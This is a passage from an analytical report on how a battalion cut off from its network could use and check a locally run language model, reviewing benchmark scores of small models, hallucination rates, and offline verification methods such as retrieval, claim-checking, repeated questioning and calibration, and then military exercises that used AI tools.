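| Comparison | 0.77 to 0.84 for closed models | GPT-5 | 8 to 10 for analysts |

Information alone cannot explain the difference, because the models in *WARBENCH* had the most information and did worst. The type of task probably explains much of it. A model can answer a doctrine question by recalling an existing answer or finding it in a passage, but planning requires a new answer that satisfies many conditions at once, such as the terrain, ammunition, timing and law.

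Size also matters for planning. The large open models scored at least three times as high as the small ones on the same scenarios with the same information. But *WARBENCH* tested no models between 4 billion and several hundred billion parameters, the range that includes those most useful to a battalion. None of the three tests had a model of 20 to 30 billion parameters write a plan.

Even a good model can be unreliable at planning. In *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*, Schroder, Raskin and colleagues (2025) adapted a commercial platform from the software company Palantir to draft courses of action for a battalion. Senior military professionals wrote the test scenarios. The system produced effective plans for some scenarios, but it also misread data and gave inconsistent results.

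For the battalion at the river, these results support using the model to look up the regiment's march rate in a manual. They give less support for asking it whether the regiment will cross, which is more like a planning question than a doctrine question. None of the results show how well a model estimates where an enemy unit is now.

### What a unit could carry in late 2026

All the models in these tests are now out of date. Phi-3 Mini, Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 date from 2024, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-20b from 2025, and Qwen3.5-4B, the newest of the small models, from early 2026. GPT-5 is also no longer a standard for comparison. HyperAI Super Neural's *Open-Source Small LLMs Reach GPT‑5‑Level Intelligence* reports that a 27-billion-parameter model with no special military training had matched GPT-5's medium setting on a general index of AI ability by April 2026.

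Its successor, Qwen3.8 27B, appeared in August 2026. In Microsoft's *Qwen3.8-27B on a Lenovo laptop* (2026), an engineer found a model of this size practical on a laptop with 64 gigabytes of memory. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, noted that Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 on the index, level with the cloud model GPT-5.6 Luna. It was one point behind open models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters.

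The company that runs the index has since revised it, so new scores cannot be compared with the earlier 52. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* now lists the model's score as 20, which is still among the best for its size. On its highest reasoning setting, the model averaged almost 29 minutes per task, even though it ran at 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. FitzGerald and colleagues measured 23 tokens a second for gpt-oss-20b on a light laptop and 95 on a powerful one. A staff with six hours until dawn could wait half an hour only for important answers.

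Models that fit on a laptop are still improving quickly. *Alibaba's latest Qwen 4 model lowers the barrier for local AI* (Downing, 2026) describes a model with 57 billion parameters, 20 billion of which form a lookup table that can stay on the disk. At four bits per parameter, the model needs 21 to 25 gigabytes of memory.

The best open models are far larger than those that fit on field hardware. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long ago a closed model first reached each open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. But Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up about 550 gigabytes even at four bits each. The gap of three to six months therefore applies to models a unit could run on a very large server, not on a laptop.

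The research group Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best models that fit on a single gaming graphics card matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. If that still holds, a model running on a laptop in December 2026 does about as well on public tests as the closed models that Li and colleagues tested for *WARBENCH* in January and February. That would be a large improvement on a score of 0.2, but nobody seems to have run the new models on the *WARBENCH* scenarios.

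The real gap may be wider, because developers often tune small models to do well on well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 tests. Open models were about four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with secret questions. The gap also depends on the subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average gap of four months across general abilities in May 2026, but about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs and six to seven months for cyber skills.

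Good test scores do not always carry over to real work. Inkling 2 Mini, a 26-billion-parameter model from November 2026, beat Qwen3.8 27B on most published programming tests. *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (Botmonster Tech, 2026) reports that it did worse than Qwen in the first independent test on real programming work, because it read the code without changing any files. A model that is good at doctrine questions could fail at staff work in some equally simple way.

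Newer models still make up facts. Inkling Small, from July 2026, has 276 billion parameters and takes up about 138 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, so it would need a server in a vehicle. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it correctly answered 31% of the questions on a difficult test of factual knowledge. It gave wrong answers to 57% of the rest, or about 39% of all the questions, and didn't answer the remaining 30%. More than half of the answers it gave were therefore wrong.

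Its larger sibling, Inkling, answered more questions correctly but also guessed more often. It got 40% right and gave wrong answers to 63% of the rest, or about 38 wrong answers per 100 questions (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Inkling would therefore have given the staff more right answers and almost the same number of wrong ones. However, these questions are much harder than most of those a staff would ask.

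### How much testing a staff would need

A unit can measure its model's error rate before it deploys, but only if it asks enough questions. Even a perfect score on ten questions is consistent with an error rate of up to about 26%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, the staff would need 59 correct answers in a row, or 92 out of 93 if the model made one mistake.

The staff would also have to test each kind of claim separately, because 59 right answers about march rates don't show how well the model estimates enemy positions. The staff can test position estimates while it still has live feeds. An officer gives the model a 36-hour-old sighting of an enemy unit, asks where the unit is now, and compares the answer with the feed. After a few dozen attempts, the staff would know how far off the model usually is when the only sighting is 36 hours old.

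## Which checks work without a network?

Testing a model before deployment measures its average error rate but can't show whether a particular answer is wrong. For that, staff need to check the answer itself, and several such checks run on a laptop. Depending on the check, a pass can mean that the answer is internally consistent, that it agrees with a document, or that it is true.

Checks that use only what is on the laptop cannot reveal a change that was never recorded there. Suppose the intelligence officer asks the local model ten times whether the bridge is intact, and it answers yes each time. Software then finds the same statement in last week's engineer report. The answer is consistent and matches a document, but it is false because someone blew up the bridge two nights ago.

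| Check | What it compares the answer with | What a pass shows | Claims it can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up the source | A page in the carried library | Agreement with a document | Reference facts; what a dated report recorded |
| Support-checking model | The passage that the answer cites | Agreement with a document | The same, but less reliably than reading the page |
| Repeating the question | The model's other answers | Agreement with itself | None |
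| Second model | Another model's answer | Agreement between models | None |
| Stated confidence | The model's rating of its own answer | Agreement with itself | None |
| Observation, own records | What people or sensors have seen | Truth, at that time and place | Dated and live facts within the unit's reach |

None of the checks can establish whether the enemy intends to cross, but even an inconclusive check can warn the staff of an error. The best way to check the march calculation is still to work it out by hand.

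### Looking it up in the carried library

The check closest to ordinary staff work is to find the source and read it. Dantas and colleagues, who tested local models on a Brazilian Air Force manual, built a passage-finding system that works without a network. To prepare the documents, the software splits each one into pieces of 1,024 tokens, very roughly 700 words. Each piece repeats the last 128 tokens of the one before, so a sentence on the boundary should appear whole in at least one piece. The software also deletes duplicates, reads the text inside diagrams and uses a small image model to caption figures.

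An embedding model then turns each piece into a list of 1,024 numbers, so pieces with similar meanings get similar numbers. When an officer asks for a motorized regiment's night march rate, the same model turns the question into numbers, and the software picks the 20 pieces whose numbers are closest. This search is fast because the software has already processed the library, but a page on supply columns might come as close as the right one. A re-ranking model therefore reads the question together with each of the 20 pieces and scores the match. The software drops the poor matches and gives the language model at most five pieces to answer from.

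Each piece of text keeps its document's title and page number, so the officer can open the manual and read the march rate. Search and a one-letter answer together took as little as three seconds, so an officer can skip the language model and get just the page almost at once.

A staff copying this design would need to change two things. The database stores a title, a page number and the type of passage, but apparently no date, which matters much more for engineer reports than for a manual. The system also turns users' complaints into rules that it adds to later questions. That worked well for formatting, but a complaint such as "stop warning me about the bridge" could affect every later answer about the bridge.

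The language model may also fail to use the page that the software finds. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, gave small models from 2024 a passage that contained the answer. With the passage, a 7-billion-parameter model at four bits correctly answered only 15% of the questions it could not answer alone, or about 21% counting partial and wordy answers. Adding the passage also made it wrong on 42% of the questions it had answered correctly alone.

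These figures probably overstate the problem. The software chose each passage because it contained the words of the answer, but a passage containing "1945" may have nothing to do with the question. About a quarter of the model's failures were refusals or hedges, which would be the right response to such a passage. Dantas and colleagues' larger models did much better with retrieved pages, though those models chose from listed options. Even so, a model's failure to find the answer in a passage is weak evidence that the answer isn't there.

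### When the document is out of date

Retrieval finds passages by subject, so it may return last week's bridge report instead of tonight's. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes a limit from 30 days to 60. Both versions match a question about the limit almost equally well. The paper cites an earlier system that kept track of versions and answered 90% of such questions correctly, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval.

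Outdated documents can make a model give wrong answers to questions it would otherwise get right. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which official guidance had changed, including the advice on a drug treatment that doctors once gave routinely after heart attacks. They took medical questions that a model answered correctly by itself and added one outdated document. A Llama model then answered wrongly 30% of the time and a Qwen model 37%. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document, the rates rose to 66% and 75%.

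That instruction resembles the usual remedy for invented facts. Dantas and colleagues, for example, instruct the model in their system to use only the retrieved passages. This is sensible for march rates, but it probably makes the model more likely to repeat an old bridge report as if it were current.

Dating the report may not help much either. In 50 cases, Ahmed and colleagues gave models the same document and question and changed only the date on which the model had to answer. The models mostly gave the same answer whether or not the guidance still applied. When the prompt included the date the guidance stopped applying, a 72-billion-parameter model changed its answer correctly in all 50 cases, and a 70-billion-parameter model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, which are closer to what a battalion could carry, improved only modestly.

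The staff could therefore set their own limit, such as treating any bridge report as expired after 12 hours, and have ordinary software apply it. The limit would be a guess, because a bridge report has no official date of withdrawal, as medical guidance does, and a bridge can fall an hour after an engineer inspects it. The software would also have to calculate a report's age from the time of the observation, since a file copied yesterday may describe last week. Ahmed and colleagues found that a preference for recent documents prevented some errors when the dates were accurate, but could favour outdated documents when the dates were wrong.

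Deleting expired reports would be a mistake. *HoH* (2025), a benchmark of outdated information, found that filtering passages by time also removed relevant ones. It also found that models gave many misleading answers when they had only outdated passages, which is all the battalion has while it is cut off. The officer needs to see the old report with its age in large type, such as "Intact six days ago, current status unknown."

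### Does the cited passage support the claim?

Language models add unsupported statements even when they are given the source. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites an October 2026 comparison in which the newest models from four large developers had error rates of 6.5% to 19.2% when summarising a document. An officer can catch these errors by reading the page, but may not have time to check forty claims this way. A support-checking model estimates how likely it is that a claim follows from a given passage.

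Very small models can check claims on an ordinary laptop processor. In *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, Faujdar and Kadvani (2026) used a model with 184 million parameters that checked about four claims a second. On short answers to questions, it caught 63% of the invented answers, and 87% of the answers it flagged were invented. Combining it with a simple measure of similarity raised the share caught to 77% but lowered the share of correct flags to 82%. The invented answers came from ChatGPT, which was told to make them plausible, so they may differ from a local model's accidental errors.

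The same checker did little better than chance on long summaries. Given one faithful and one faulty summary, it rated the faulty one as more suspect only 57% of the time. Much of the problem was that it read only the first 800 characters of each document. When Faujdar and Kadvani split the documents into chunks and compared every sentence of the summary with every chunk, the figure rose to 68%, but the check took about twenty times as much computation.

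Larger checkers do better, but not by as much as their size might suggest, and size seems to matter far less for checking claims than for drawing up a battle plan. Hobbs and Hinson used a test of 29,320 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported. It measures balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. Their own system, which their company is developing, scored 79.5%, but it sends claims to models at three providers, so a disconnected unit could not use it as it stands. A single 9-billion-parameter model scored 77.8%. *HalluGuard* (2025) lists a general-purpose 32-billion-parameter model at 77.6% on the same test.

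A score near 78% still lets many errors through. Two of the models in Hobbs and Hinson's system, when used alone, each accepted about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones. If a staff ran 1,000 cited claims through such a checker and 100 were unsupported, it would catch 67 of those, miss 33, and wrongly flag 99 supported claims. About 96% of the claims that passed would have support, compared with 90% of all the claims, but only about 40% of the flagged claims would be unsupported. The checker is therefore more useful for choosing which pages to read first than for deciding which claims to reject.

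A checker can raise a false alarm when a claim draws on more than one source passage. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a self-hosted research system, found that the claims its checker rejected were typically combinations of several passages, not inventions, because the checker looked at only one passage at a time. For example, "The regiment can arrive by dawn" combines a march rate from a manual with a distance from a sighting report. The staff should split such a claim into single statements and check each one.

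The staff should also include the date in each claim, because a checker may otherwise accept "the bridge is intact" based on last week's report.

### Asking the same question again

A model that is guessing may guess differently each time, so an officer can repeat a question and see whether the answers vary. Comparing the wording is a crude way to do this, because "by 04:00" and "before four in the morning" use different words for the same answer. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed a better measure, semantic entropy, in 2023. A small model tests whether two answers imply each other, and software puts those that do into one group. If p is the share of answers in a group, then

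semantic entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over all the groups. Ten answers with one meaning score 0. If six have one meaning, three another and one a third, the score is about 1.3. Ten different meanings score 3.3.

The main drawback of repeating a question is the time it takes. At the speeds in the Brazilian test, ten repeats would take from half a minute for a small model giving only answers to twenty minutes or more for a larger model that also justifies them. Stopping once the answers clearly agree would save some of this time. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, avoid repetition by measuring how uncertain the model is about each word while it writes a single answer.

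*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) found measures of this kind useful on small models at 16, 8 and 4 bits. Measuring how many words the replies share may work as well. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, 2026) tested two models with 3 billion parameters at four bits, using five repeats per question. Semantic entropy ranked a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one 69% of the time for one model and 89% for the other. Word overlap did so 84% and 87% of the time. The paper emphasises that the order of the methods reversed between the two models, but the models got only 12 and 5 of their 200 questions right, which is far too few to rank the methods. For short answers, an officer can probably just read the ten replies and compare them.

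Asking a model the same question repeatedly catches random slips but misses any mistake that the model makes every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, separated errors that varied across 15 repeats from errors that stayed the same. Semantic entropy picked out the varying errors 82% to 92% of the time but did no better than chance on the constant ones, because a constant answer has zero entropy whether it is right or wrong. Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many constant ones, so repetition may catch a smaller share of the remaining errors as local models improve.

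An old sighting can cause this kind of error for the battalion. The officer asks ten times whether the regiment can reach the crossing by dawn. The search returns the same 36-hour-old report each time, so every run assumes the regiment is 60 km away. All ten answers are yes, so the entropy is zero. But the regiment drove off yesterday and is now 120 km away. At 15 km/h, it could not arrive before 07:00.

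The ten answers together are only slightly more reliable than one. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the regiment has moved far enough to make the answer wrong, and a 10% chance in each run of a random slip, such as misreading the distance. One answer then has a 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%, chance of being right. Ten matching answers practically rule out a slip, which raises the chance to 70%, and a hundred would not raise it further. An officer who treated the ten answers as independent, each with a 37% chance of being wrong, would put the chance that all of them were wrong at about 1 in 21,000, when it is actually 30%.

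Models also repeat their own mistakes when no faulty document is involved. In Ding (2026), *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, 53 people put hard science questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models 50 times each. The largest model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the questions, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. A smaller GPT-4.1 model was less consistent, but its consistency was a better guide to whether it was right. These were cloud models and unusually difficult questions, so a staff should not expect the same rates from a local model looking up march tables.

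### Asking a different model

A model from another developer had different training, so it may not make the same mistake. How much this helps depends on how often each model errs and how far their errors coincide. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share of false claims that both models accept as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each model accepts and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each accepts 25% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept about 6%. In one of their tests, the average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. With those values, both models accept 13% and 11%. If the second model came from the same family but accepted only half as many false claims, the figure would fall to about 8%.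 A more accurate second model can therefore be a better choice than a more different one.

Their measurements of 15 open models fit this. When they read the models' internal activity instead of their printed answers, both models in a same-family pair accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. Another way of reading the activity gave 8.4% and 8.9%, so the mixed pairs did very slightly worse.

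*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared how often many pairs of models gave the same wrong answer on two sets of test results. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one set and 60% on the other, at least about twice the rate expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common. Ding found something similar between GPT-4.1 and three Claude models, although each comparison is based on only 12 to 15 questions.

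| Source | Models | Measure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* | Many pairs, two sets of tests | Same wrong answer, when both are wrong | 42% and 60% |
| Ding | GPT-4.1 and three Claude models | Same wrong option, when both are wrong | 50% to 71% |
| Gorbett and colleagues | Pairs among 15 open models, printed answers | Both accept a false claim | 13% of false claims |
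| Tan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-70B | The second consistently repeats the first one's constant error | 9.6% of those errors |

The lowest figure is consistent with the others because Tan and colleagues counted every question on which the first model made a constant error, including those the second model answered correctly. A second model may well disagree with a constant error, and that disagreement is a useful warning. Agreement is much weaker evidence, since up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted in Gorbett and colleagues' tests were false.

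A staff can expose some of these errors by asking a model opposite questions in separate sessions. For example, they can ask whether the regiment will reach the crossing before 05:00, and then whether it will reach the crossing at 05:00 or later, or not at all. Exactly one must be true, so a model that accepts both is wrong about one of them, and the staff can see this without knowing the regiment's position. On printed answers, Gorbett and colleagues found that this method revealed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted. It missed the rest because both models accepted the false statement and rejected the true one, so their answers were as consistent as correct answers would be.

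The second model has to be different from the first. *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model assigns drones and ground robots to guard a checkpoint. The system's judge, which the paper describes as independent, is the same model with a different prompt. The judge can catch a rule violation that the model overlooked while planning, such as an unguarded gate, but it shares any misconception built into the model's parameters. The best model tested, with 2 billion parameters, succeeded at all ten test missions, but under one of the two scoring methods the judge decided what counted as success.

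Even two truly different models would both start from the same old sighting, so their agreement about the regiment's position adds almost nothing.

### The model's stated confidence

An officer can also ask the model to rate its confidence in an answer. The rating is useful only if the model is calibrated, meaning that answers it rates at 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Small models are often poorly calibrated. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found that Llama-3-8B gave high confidence to many wrong answers as well as to right ones. Further training shifted many of the wrong answers from high confidence to low, but few battalions could train a model themselves.

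Quantisation can make calibration worse. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) summarises a 2024 study in which rounding to four bits increased calibration error, mostly on questions where the original model was unsure. It also cites later work that corrected the model's confidence afterwards without retraining.

A model's apparent confidence partly reflects a tendency to choose a particular position in a list. When Ding shuffled the answer options, a GPT-4.1 model's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, although the sample was small and the size of the drop is uncertain. In *Bits or permutations?*, Khan, L and Misri (2026) tested a much smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, at four bits and found an average gap of 33 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy. Asking each question four times with the options in a different order, then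 averaging the results, cut the gap to 9 points and raised accuracy from 35% to 48%. A field model would be much larger and probably less erratic, but reordering takes only three extra runs. If an officer asks a model to choose between "before dawn", "after dawn" and "not coming", it is worth repeating the question with those options in different orders.

The staff can do a rough calibration while the link still works. If the model assigns 90% confidence to its answers on 100 test questions and 70 are right, the staff should read its "90%" as about 70%. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tests a more formal version, in which software sets a cut-off and withholds any answer that falls below it. When the researchers quantized the model (rounded it to lower precision), errors stayed near or below the chosen limit as long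 as they set the cut-off on that same quantized model. Quantization had more effect on how many questions the system would answer.

A confidence cut-off is only reliable if the test questions resemble the questions the staff asks during an outage. A staff that tests the model on 36-hour-old sightings may find that estimates the model gives with 90% confidence are right only 40% of the time. This helps the staff decide how much to trust similar estimates, but it doesn't tell them where a missing regiment is.

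### Looking for yourself

Direct observation and the unit's own records provide information that the model did not produce. For example, after the model in Solanki and colleagues' system orders a drone to the north gate, the system compares the order with the position the drone reports. This shows whether the drone moved, whatever the model predicted. Solanki and colleagues tested the system only in simulation, where every position report arrives and is accurate.

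The staff can settle most claims about a battalion's own companies from its fuel returns, vehicle positions and radio logs, which stay current as long as the companies can report. These records contain much less about the enemy, but the staff should still search them before sending anyone out to check, because a company's log may record engine noise to the north at 19:00 that nobody thought important at the time.

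A patrol can settle more if the staff first works out where it should look. Suppose it watches the road 20 km from the crossing, on the regiment's side of the river, instead of waiting at the crossing. If no column has passed by 04:00, the regiment can't reach the crossing along that road before 05:00, even at the planning guide's top night speed of 20 km/h. The staff could then disprove the model's estimate an hour before dawn without knowing where the regiment is. This works only if the patrol can get there and reach the staff by radio, and if the enemy has no other road.

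Likewise, one look at the bridge tonight is worth more than any number of checks on last week's report. But sending soldiers to look takes time and puts them at risk, so the quicker, safer checks are useful for deciding where to send them.

### Systems that answer only from trusted data

Six officers and a professor at the U.S. Army War College want staffs to avoid much of this checking by using a different kind of system. In War Room (2026), the college's online journal, they propose "axiomatic" AI, which would retrieve facts from authoritative sources and combine them using formal logic instead of predicting likely words. They report that even the most advanced language models made up facts and mixed official doctrine with commentary, but they give no error rates.

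Their warning that models change unpredictably as people use them does not apply to a local model, because the parameters on a laptop stay the same until someone replaces the file. Their main point is sound, though. When a march rate comes straight from the manual and ordinary software does the multiplication, the result doesn't need a support-checker or ten repeats.

The difficulty is where the trusted data would be. The article lists doctrine, technical manuals, Army logistics databases, and the unit's common operating and intelligence pictures, which are shared displays of friendly and enemy positions. It also says the system must work inside the Army's trusted data environment, which staffs already struggle to access because of permissions and security rules. It does not discuss what happens when a unit loses its connection to that environment.

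A unit can carry its manuals, so without a network the system could still look up the march rate and do the calculation, probably more reliably than a language model. Its databases would be copies that become more outdated every hour, except for whatever the battalion updates itself. The intelligence would end with the last sighting, 36 hours ago, and no database records what the enemy commander intends.

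Formal logic guarantees a true conclusion only from true premises. If the system stores "the bridge is intact" without a date, it can prove that the regiment can cross even after the bridge has been destroyed, and officers may trust a proof more than a chatbot's paragraph. If it stores "the bridge was intact last Saturday", it can't conclude anything about tonight, and giving no answer is more useful to the battalion at 23:00 than a confident yes. Adding a rule that bridges stay intact until someone reports otherwise would lead the system to the same mistake as the language model. The proposal's value to a disconnected unit therefore depends on whether every record includes the time of the observation, and on how the system handles records that are too old.

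## Reports from exercises and from past operations

The U.S. military has begun trying language models in exercises, mostly to save time. No public account describes an exercise in which organizers cut a staff's communications, left it with a local model and counted how many of the model's errors the staff caught. Accident inquiries come closer to such a test in one respect, because investigators worked out afterwards what a crew with poor communications could have checked.

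| Exercise or project | Use of AI | Did anyone cut the links? | Where the model ran | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101st Airborne brigade, April 2026 | Sorting drone reports, drafting orders | Not the staff's; companies went silent by choice | Not stated, probably a data centre | Speed and volume |
| Army planning tool COA-GPT, July 2026 | Drafting courses of action | Not stated | Not stated | Speed |
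| Army command-and-control prototypes, 2025 | Picking out possible targets | Not stated | Not stated; the Army wants models at the front too | None on accuracy |
| Marines' Project Dynamis, 2026 | Planned: keeping AI tools running locally | Tests with poor communications, but perhaps not without the cloud | Planned: a local network | None yet |
| Pacific special operations pilot, 2026 | Taking over some staff tasks | No sign of it | Mostly the cloud in the first design | None |
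| Network set-up trial, 2025 | Finding faults in network settings | No, the model needed a connection | A Pentagon network | Time |

### A brigade that planned faster

The fullest account is *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation* (Wright, 2026), the transcript of a press interview with the brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell. The brigade fought Geronimo, the Army's resident opposing force, for ten days at a training centre in Louisiana. Its staff had given language models the Army's doctrine and the brigade's own procedures and formats, and the personnel, intelligence, operations and logistics sections each built their own bot.

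The brigade could issue a warning order, the early notice that lets battalions start preparing, less than half an hour after division's order arrived. Brigades defending at this centre usually publish their full order at about the time Geronimo's scouts set out. Bell's order was ready 72 hours earlier. The staff also had more time for wargaming, in which officers talk through how the enemy might respond to each move. They spent an average of just over four hours on it.

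No second brigade did the same exercise without models, so the claim that the models saved time depends on Bell's comparison with what usually happens. A warning order is also one of the easier products to check, because much of it restates what division has already written, and an officer can compare the two documents without a network. An officer checking an estimate of the enemy's position has no such document to compare it with.

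The intelligence section's bot had a harder job because drones sent the brigade more than 25,000 spot reports, short notes of what they saw and where. That is one every 35 seconds, day and night. Reading them all at a minute each would have taken about 42 hours of work a day. Bell said that AI processed every report and helped the brigade respond faster than Geronimo, but he gave no error rate. If the bot garbled 2% of the reports, the staff's picture of the enemy would have contained about 500 mistakes.

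The staff could have measured the bot's error rate with or without a satellite link, because the reports came from the brigade's own drones. Showing that the rate was below 5% would take 59 randomly chosen reports, which an analyst could compare with the bot's versions in about an hour. The people who run such an exercise could also find out where the opposing force was at each hour and compare that with the brigade's estimate.

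Bell's staff did not let models develop courses of action, because he thinks the models don't really understand three-dimensional space. Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* notes that AI experts often promote this use. A month later, the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) described soldiers trying COA-GPT, an experimental tool meant to cut planning from days or hours to seconds. Officers can show it what they want by drawing on a shared map, which might reduce the problem Bell described. Neither the brigade nor the laboratory gave figures on how good the plans were.

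The brigade did use models to criticise courses of action its officers had drawn up. This seems a safer use, since a poor objection only wastes the time officers take to dismiss it. The danger is that officers will treat a lack of objections as approval.

Geronimo hunted for the brigade's transmissions, but Bell's staff does not seem to have lost communications. The two command posts connected their computers by cable, used no Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, and relied mainly on Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink satellite service. Bell said that Geronimo never found either post and that both could plan continuously. He mentioned Pentagon AI platforms but did not say where the models ran. If they ran in a data centre, as seems likely, the exercise tested a staff that could still reach its models.

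Bell's companies went without communications much more often. They kept radio silence while moving, came on the radio to attack, and went silent again, sometimes for four to eight hours. Two companies got 22 km behind Geronimo this way. At the 3 km/h walking pace given in the Army's staff guide, a company could cover 24 km in eight silent hours, so a staff can lose track of its own troops as well as the enemy's. If an officer asked a bot where a silent company was, the bot could give only its last reported or planned position, not a current sighting.

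In DefenseScoop's *101st Airborne unit put 'steel' between soldiers and the breach* (2026), Bell says that his soldiers must still be able to fight without the technology. His teams, squads, platoons and companies did their first runs of each live-fire exercise without digital aids. He did not describe a similar rule for the staff, but staff officers could easily adopt one by writing their own estimate before reading the model's, much as the West Point cadets in Kahn and colleagues' experiment made their own identification before receiving advice.

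### Projects meant for poor connections

Project Dynamis is the Marine Corps' part of a Pentagon programme to share data among troops, drones, satellites and commanders. Marine Corps documents describe tests in which communications were "degraded or denied", but Defense One found it hard to learn whether the testers ever cut access to the cloud. In 2024 the officer then leading the project said the wider programme would not succeed without the cloud. The Marines planned to evaluate local networking software from Ditto, which had run experiments with U.S. special operations units and Nordic forces, but Defense One reports no results from those experiments.

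In the Pacific, distance is a problem even when the links work. Defense One's *How a former Marine is rewriting the future of battlefield AI* reports that 9,000 miles separate the command's headquarters in Hawaii from its second-largest data centre. Bala Selvam, chief technical officer of Special Operations Command Pacific, worked with Amazon's cloud business on small computing nodes that would each support a battalion rather than a division. Joshua Hobgood of Amazon said they first assumed that there would be a connection until a conflict began and that the models would do most of their work in the cloud, but later concluded that smaller models close to the troops could do more of it.

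One advantage of that early assumption for checking would be that, if a node keeps updating until the fighting starts, the library the battalion carries will be up to date on the first day. By the end of a 36-hour outage, though, the battalion will be in the same position as the one at the river.

Selvam also took away his colleagues' computers. They had to do their tasks on whiteboards and walk to the operations centre to hand them in, and they got each tool back only when they could say what they needed it for. This showed which software the staff actually used. A similar trial that removed access to databases and outside analysts could show which sources a staff uses to check its work. Selvam's colleagues lost their software but could still ask one another, and presumably the rest of the command, for information.

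Staffs with working communications are getting used to more data sources. By May 2026 the Pentagon's War Data Platform drew on about 4,000 sources from more than 55 organisations, and the Pentagon added dozens of live feeds during the war with Iran. A staff that works with these feeds every day will lose more information when the link fails.

The Army is testing prototypes of a new command-and-control system with two divisions. *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025) reports that the 4th Infantry Division trained AI models to search sensor data and propose targets, and the commander then decides whether to fire. Colonel Chris Anderson, who manages data and AI for the programme, said that storage and computing power are almost unlimited at the strategic level but that "down at the foxhole, it's an entirely different story." The Army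 had published no accuracy figures for these models.

The Army also wants soldiers to be able to fine-tune models (train them further on new data) in the field. This could help a unit adapt its model to a particular enemy. But the fine-tuned model would differ from the one the unit tested before deploying, so the unit would have to measure the error rate again.

### A model that needed a network to set one up

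The best-controlled of these trials tested network setup rather than estimates of the enemy. Marines often have to set up a voice and data network in the field, and a wrong setting can delay them by hours or days. In *Artificial Intelligence for Tactical Network Troubleshooting*, Jaimes and Mendez (2025) gave some teams a language model that had the correct baseline settings and could check the working network against them. These teams set up their network in half the time that teams without AI needed. If the model had no effect, a difference that large would occur less than 5% of the time.

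The model ran on NIPRGPT, a chatbot that the U.S. Air Force hosted on the Pentagon's unclassified network, so the teams needed one working connection to get help with another. A unit with a spare satellite terminal could still use the chatbot, but a unit that had lost every link could not. A model running on a laptop could do the same job if someone had already copied the baseline settings to the laptop, though Jaimes and Mendez did not test one.

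The task also suits a language model unusually well, because the team can test every suggestion within minutes. If a suggested setting is wrong, the team changes it, sees that the network still doesn't work, and tries something else. We can infer little from the time saved about tasks where a team cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one until the enemy arrives. We also can't infer how many wrong suggestions the teams had to try.

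*AI as a Higher Headquarters* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes how instructors at the Army's staff college had a language model play the higher headquarters in the final exercise of an officers' course. A college could use the same set-up to study lost links with little extra effort, by having the simulated headquarters stop replying halfway through. A staff in the field should be more careful, because if it asks its local model to play the division it can no longer reach, the reply may be realistic but will contain no intelligence from division.

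### The Tornado that a Patriot crew took for a missile

In each of the three historical cases below, people had to decide whether to act on information they could not fully confirm, as the battalion must. None of the cases involved a language model. They are famous because of how they ended, which makes them a selected sample. Crews with broken radios who correctly held their fire rarely become the subject of an inquiry, so these cases can show how a check fails but not how often checks fail.

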